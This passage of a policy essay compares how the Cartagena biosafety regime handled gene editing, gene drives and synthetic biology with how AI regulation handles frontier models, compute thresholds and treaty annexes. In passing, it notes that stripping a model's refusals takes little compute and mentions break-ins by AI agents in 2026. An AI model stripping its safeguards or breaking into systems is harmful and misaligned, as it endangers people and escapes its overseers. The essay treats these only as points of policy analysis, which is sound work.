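A law requiring approval before each new frontier model went on sale would extend these conditions to general-purpose AI, especially if a regulator's silence counted as refusal. Existing users might not object much, since they would keep their current models, just as Filipino farmers kept their modified maize when Golden Rice lost its permit. But AI developers can lobby for a product before it has any users, as they did in India in 2024, and they have far more money than the public institutes behind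 Golden Rice.

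## How the regime handled gene editing and synthetic biology

Governments wrote the Protocol's definition of a living modified organism in the 1990s, when modifying a crop nearly always meant adding a gene from another species. Biologists can now change a few letters of a plant's own DNA, or give an insect a gene that spreads through the wild population by itself. The Protocol's members have argued about these techniques for more than a decade, but the only guidance they have agreed on specifically for them is voluntary and deals mainly with mosquitoes.

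### Gene-edited plants and the treaty's definition

Under Article 3, the treaty covers any living organism with "a novel combination of genetic material" obtained through modern biotechnology. The article defines modern biotechnology as laboratory techniques that overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination and that traditional breeders do not use. A soybean with a bacterial gene clearly qualifies.

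A gene-edited plant may contain no foreign DNA. The best-known editing tool, CRISPR, uses a short piece of RNA to guide an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. The cell often repairs the cut imperfectly, and losing or gaining a few letters of DNA can switch a gene off. Breeders usually add the gene for the enzyme to the plant, then cross the edited plant and keep only the offspring that inherited the edit without that gene, so the plant they sell contains no foreign DNA. In 2021 a Japanese company began selling a tomato edited with CRISPR to contain more GABA, an amino acid that the company links to lower blood pressure.

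Governments can read the definition either way. The developer used a laboratory technique and produced a new sequence, which suggests that the tomato is covered. But the same kind of mutation could arise by chance in a field or in seeds a breeder has irradiated, so it is hard to say which natural barrier the developer overcame. Argentina exempted such plants in 2015 and Brazil in 2018, and India later did much the same. In July 2018, however, the EU's highest court held that gene-edited organisms fall under the EU's law on genetically modified organisms.

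Customs officers cannot resolve the difference with a test, because a laboratory can find a mutation it knows about but cannot show whether it came from an editing tool or arose by chance. The exemption also depends on developers checking their work properly. An American company edited cattle so that they would not grow horns, and believed it had made no other changes. In 2019 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration reported that one of the bulls carried bacterial DNA, including genes for antibiotic resistance.

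In 2024 the Protocol's Compliance Committee recommended that the parties consider what these differing interpretations meant for the treaty. EU members and the large crop exporters disagreed sharply, and the parties settled for encouraging governments to submit information about their national rules. Member countries can therefore still disagree about whether the same seed is a living modified organism.

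### Gene drives and consent

Gene drives easily meet the definition but are hard to handle under the consent procedure. Normally an animal passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome and copies itself into the gap, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

Suppose 1% of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population carry a gene drive. An ordinary gene that neither helped nor harmed the mosquitoes would stay at about 1%. If the drive copies itself perfectly, offspring lack it only when both parents pass on an unmodified copy, so the share of unmodified copies is squared each generation, falling from 0.99 to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92. After seven generations the drive is in 72% of the copies, and after nine it is in more than 99%. Real drives are less efficient, because copying sometimes fails and resistance can evolve. But in 2018 researchers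 at Imperial College London introduced a drive that sterilises females into caged mosquito populations, and it spread to every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, after which the populations collapsed.

A government that approved a release of modified mosquitoes would in practice be deciding for its neighbours too. Third World Network argues that the insects would almost certainly spread across borders and that nobody could recall them if something went wrong. Advance informed agreement requires an exporter, so it would not cover mosquitoes that fly across a border on their own. The Protocol's duty to notify neighbours of an accidental release would still apply, but notification does little to stop a population that is already spreading.

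Gene-drive mosquitoes could also do much more good than most modified crops, since malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, mostly young African children. National decisions still matter during the research stage. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government halted the work of Target Malaria, a research consortium, days after the consortium released modified mosquitoes there. Those mosquitoes carried no gene drive, so the government could stop the experiment before anyone released a modification designed to spread through wild populations.

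### One voluntary guide and none for fish

In 2018 the parties agreed on a process for choosing which new risks deserved special guidance. *Risk assessment and risk management (Articles 15 and 16)* (2018), a draft decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), required parties to identify a topic as a priority and clearly describe why it is hard to assess with existing methods. They also had to consider whether the organism could cause serious or irreversible harm, cross borders, or soon come into use. The criteria are sensible, but parties could still reject a topic that met them.

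The process began with gene drives and modified fish. In 2022 the parties ordered guidance on gene drives, with a focus on mosquitoes, but none on fish. Dass, a member of the group that wrote the guidance, explains in IPS's *Biodiversity Meet Suggests New Guidelines on Synthetic Biology Amid Persisting Questions* (2024) that this was the nearest practical use because scientists were already developing gene-drive mosquitoes to control malaria in Africa. That is a fair reason to start with mosquitoes, but it explains less well why the guidance covers so little else, since researchers are also exploring gene drives in rodents.

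The CBD text of the 2024 decision "welcomes" the finished guidance and invites governments to use it. The parties did not formally adopt it. They could have created a binding duty by amending Annex III, the treaty's rules for risk assessment. The guidance still has some legal weight, because Article 15 requires risk assessments to take account of recognised techniques.

The expert group had seen no need for separate guidance on fish. Others disagreed, because fish can swim between countries and may breed with wild relatives. Biologists in Brazil had already reported in 2022 that fluorescent zebrafish, modified by a company for aquariums, had escaped from fish farms and were breeding in streams in the Atlantic Forest. Nobody has shown that the zebrafish did serious damage, but their escape suggests that it was not too early to consider guidance on fish.

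The parties tried again in 2025. An expert group met in Montreal that July to consider the topics listed in CBD's *Synthesis of submissions of information on risk assessment* (2025). At scientific talks in Panama in October, an early CBD draft would have required guidance on both modified fish and modified microorganisms. By the end of the meeting, CBD's *Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms* (2025) offered at most two new voluntary guides. Delegates left the choice of topics in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and the candidates included algae, fish, microorganisms and organisms that carry their own editing machinery. In *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop*, Lim (2025) describes how the proposal shrank during the talks and blames a small minority of parties. Lim writes for Third World Network, which wants more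 guidance, but the drafts support the account that the proposal shrank.

### Scanning for new techniques, and the Yerevan meetings

Synthetic biology is a loose term for designing or redesigning living things, from new metabolic pathways in yeast to cells built largely from scratch. Members of the CBD first discussed it in 2012, urged precaution in 2014, and since 2016 have worked with a definition so broad that it covers almost all modern biotechnology.

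In 2022 the governments set up a process to scan for new techniques, monitor them and assess their effects. A group of experts from several disciplines supported the process for two years and proposed five priorities, including gene drives, self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, and the combination of synthetic biology with artificial intelligence. In 2024 the governments only noted this work and did not mention the priorities in their decision.

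Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024), in *COP16*, describe the result as hollowed out but not dead. The decision did not explicitly continue the scanning process, though some assessment remained on a smaller scale. CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2024) includes terms of reference for another expert group, but its main new task is an action plan, ordered by governments, to help poorer countries gain skills, technology and knowledge in the field. Many of these countries want that help, but it is a poor substitute for monitoring the technology's dangers.

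Delegates had not agreed on the action plan when preparatory talks ended in Nairobi in August 2026. CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2026) shows that they were still undecided on whether to "adopt" the plan or "take note of" it, and whether to call it voluntary. Third World Network attributed the unfinished text to major differences and a lack of time. The plan was not unusual in being unfinished, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) notes that several recommendations from these talks went to the October conference heavily bracketed.

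At that conference, held in Yerevan, Armenia, delegates adopted eight decisions under the Protocol on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026). CBD's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists decisions on risk assessment and synthetic biology but doesn't give their terms. Even the strongest versions of the drafts that delegates brought to Yerevan offered only voluntary guidance and an action plan, with no new duty to assess or restrict anything.

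### The argument that the regime is being de-legalized

In 2025 legal scholars called this pattern "de-legalization". They measure how far international law governs a subject by whether the rules bind states, how precise the rules are, and how much authority governments give others to interpret and apply them. They argue that decisions on biotechnology under the CBD have weakened in all three respects since 2010.

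The mosquito guidance is their clearest example of weaker duties. They cite the 2022 global biodiversity framework for vaguer wording, since its non-binding targets never mention precaution and its biosafety target repeats language from the Convention. They also examine the Cali Fund, which governments created to collect money from companies that profit from genetic data. EconoTimes gives the suggested rates as 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue, but these are only indicative, and governments are invited, not required, to encourage companies to pay. The scanning process shows the loss of delegated authority, since governments asked experts to identify priorities and then ignored their list.

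"De-legalization" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the Protocol's consent procedure and its duty to assess risk are as binding as they were in 2003. Its members have not repealed old rules but have become less willing to add new ones, which matters a good deal when the technology changes. They did not turn earlier guidance into law either. In 2016 they only took note of a long general guide to risk assessment that experts had spent years writing. Voluntary measures also sometimes come before binding ones. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010, on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, followed years of voluntary guidelines.

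The scholars attribute the change mainly to trade and industry. In the 1990s most developing countries had little biotechnology of their own, so they expected to bear the risks while exporters earned the profits. Brazil has since become one of the largest producers of modified crops. China and India have large biotechnology industries, and China began licensing companies to sell modified maize and soybean seed at the end of 2023. The African Union now emphasises what biotechnology could do for farming, and some African governments are interested in gene drives against malaria. Environmental groups have shifted much of their attention to climate change.

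Brazil fits this explanation best, since it opposed stricter rules on grain soon after it legalised modified soya. India fits less well, because it exempted gene-edited plants from its rules but still allows farmers to grow only one modified crop, cotton. Its interest in producing one kind of organism did not lead it to relax the rules for the others.

### Europe loosens its rules

The EU's change of position is the most striking, because it had done so much to get precaution into the treaty. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the terms of a new law on gene-edited plants. A plant whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding will be exempt from most rules on modified crops once officials confirm that it qualifies. Its seed will need a label, but food made from it will not. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers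 or make a known insecticide will stay under the stricter rules, as will plants with more complex changes.

The Commission's original 2023 proposal separated simple changes from complex ones by limiting the number of modifications to twenty per plant and restricting their type. France's food safety agency objected that the criteria lacked adequate scientific justification. The objection is sound, because one change can make a plant toxic while twenty others have no important effect. But a regulator who wants to exempt a large class of plants without studying each one needs a rule that a laboratory can apply.

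That same December, the Commission also proposed changing the law on selling genetically modified microorganisms so that those posing little risk would face lighter requirements. Parliament and the member states had to consider the proposal in 2026. Microbes are harder to exempt as a class than plants because they can swap genes with unrelated species and nobody can see where they have spread.

Interests could explain Europe's change too. The German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, and European seed firms wanted to use gene editing at home. But a simpler explanation is that regulators learned more about the risks. For decades breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals and selected useful plants from thousands of random mutations, mostly without special approval. An edit usually makes far fewer changes and puts them where the breeder wants them. In 2020 the European Food Safety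 Authority found no new hazards in the simpler kinds of edit compared with conventional breeding. Older modified crops also have a good safety record.

Supporters of gene-drive research also see the 2024 decisions as progress. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) calls them a turning point because they gave national authorities a reference for their assessments and promised training. The network's approval is unsurprising, since it exists to support this research. Still, a short guide that regulators use may well protect people better than a binding rule they cannot carry out.

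Experience is a good reason to relax the rules for a tomato with one gene switched off, but it doesn't justify ending the scanning for new techniques, because nobody has experience with a self-spreading vaccine. If governments had been responding only to what they had learned, they would have moved their attention from familiar crops to unfamiliar organisms. They did this for mosquitoes but declined to do it for fish, which suggests that both learning and producers' interests influenced their decisions.

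### Training compute as a definition

Lawmakers have defined frontier models by the number of computing operations used to train them, for much the same reason that the Commission counted edits. The number is easy to check and roughly tracks what they care about, but it goes out of date.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this within six months of the EU's AI Act taking effect. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the Act's threshold of 10^25. A month later DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1 matched a leading OpenAI model on many tests of mathematics and programming. Developers can now also improve a model's answers by having it reason longer at each use, and that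 computing does not count as training.

The threshold can also cover too many models. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models trained with over 10^25 operations, a level that only the most advanced had reached two years earlier. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more ordinary models, while efficient methods let some dangerous ones stay below it.

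The AI Act is easier to adjust than the Protocol. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or its number of users. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure the Commission writes under powers the Act gives it. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. Under the Protocol, by contrast, a new rule needs the active agreement of the parties.

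Small modifications are also a problem for AI law. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 indicate that someone who modifies another company's model should generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. This spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for their customers. But removing a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that amount. As with a gene edit, the size of the change is a poor guide to its effect. The Commission can revise these guidelines without a new law, so it could add a test based on what a modified model can do.

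### Late standards and fast releases

Delegating the details works only if somebody finishes them on time. The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses partly because technical standards were late. The new starting dates were December 2027 at the latest for most of these uses, and August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The delay spared companies from following duties that nobody had fully specified, but it also left the public without those protections while the products spread.

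The biosafety parties, who usually meet every two years, work far more slowly than AI companies. They ordered the gene-drive guidance in December 2022 and welcomed it in November 2024. In between, OpenAI alone released GPT-4, GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1. Guidance written for GPT-4 would hardly have covered o1. The delay did less harm in biosafety than it would in AI, because scientists needed years to move a gene drive from a cage to a field and had to seek national permission at each stage. An AI company can release a finished model to millions of users in a day.

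### Whether producers of AI will resist rules

European governments have already behaved like producers. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general models that other AI products depend on, and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a promising new developer in Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Their opposition softened the rules, but the final law kept binding duties for the most powerful models.

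More governments will probably take this position as they gain domestic AI companies to protect. But while a public university could develop a modified crop on a modest budget, training a frontier model costs far more than most countries can afford. Many countries will build products on models from the United States or China. Their firms will want cheap access to those models and so have a reason to oppose restrictions, while their governments will still want protection from accidents abroad. It is hard to predict which concern will prevail.

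Experience may also push in the opposite direction. People had less reason to fear modified crops as harvests passed without a disaster, and each new variety resembled the last. AI models gain abilities between versions, so a good record with one is weaker evidence about the next. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 made several governments more cautious, including some with AI developers in their own countries. Leading companies may even favour strict standards that they can meet but smaller rivals cannot.

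### Annexes and expiry dates

Some treaties can update their technical parts without every member ratifying the change. If parties to the Montreal Protocol fail to reach consensus, they can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on its list by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its lists of controlled chemicals in an annex. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members agreed in November 2019 to add the Novichok family to the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. An AI treaty could put its computing thresholds and list of dangerous capabilities in a similar annex, and keep the basic duties to test and report in the main text.

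The Cartagena Protocol already has such a procedure, and it has not been enough by itself. Its parties can amend Annex III by a two-thirds vote as a last resort, and the change then binds every party that does not object within a year. They have never used this procedure to write rules for gene drives or modified fish. The Novichok amendment succeeded because a recent attack had left hardly anyone willing to defend the weapon, whereas gene drives and modified fish have respectable supporters.

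A stronger design would let an expert body change the annex unless a majority of members objected within a few months. A small minority could then no longer block an update, as one apparently did in Panama. But governments would give up real control, and the United States in particular has rejected international authority over AI. Governments might accept this procedure more readily for test methods and computing thresholds than for a decision to stop a model's release.

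Expiry dates suit some rules better than others. One would have improved Kenya's import ban by forcing ministers to publish a case for renewal after the rat study was discredited. A temporary ban on a type of AI model could likewise lapse after a year unless regulators produced new evidence. But if a basic duty to test models expired, opponents could end it by blocking renewal, which is easy in a body that works by consensus. It would be safer to set an expiry date only for the threshold that determines which models must be tested, with a stricter default if governments fail to agree on a new one. Developers would then have a reason to help keep the threshold up to date.
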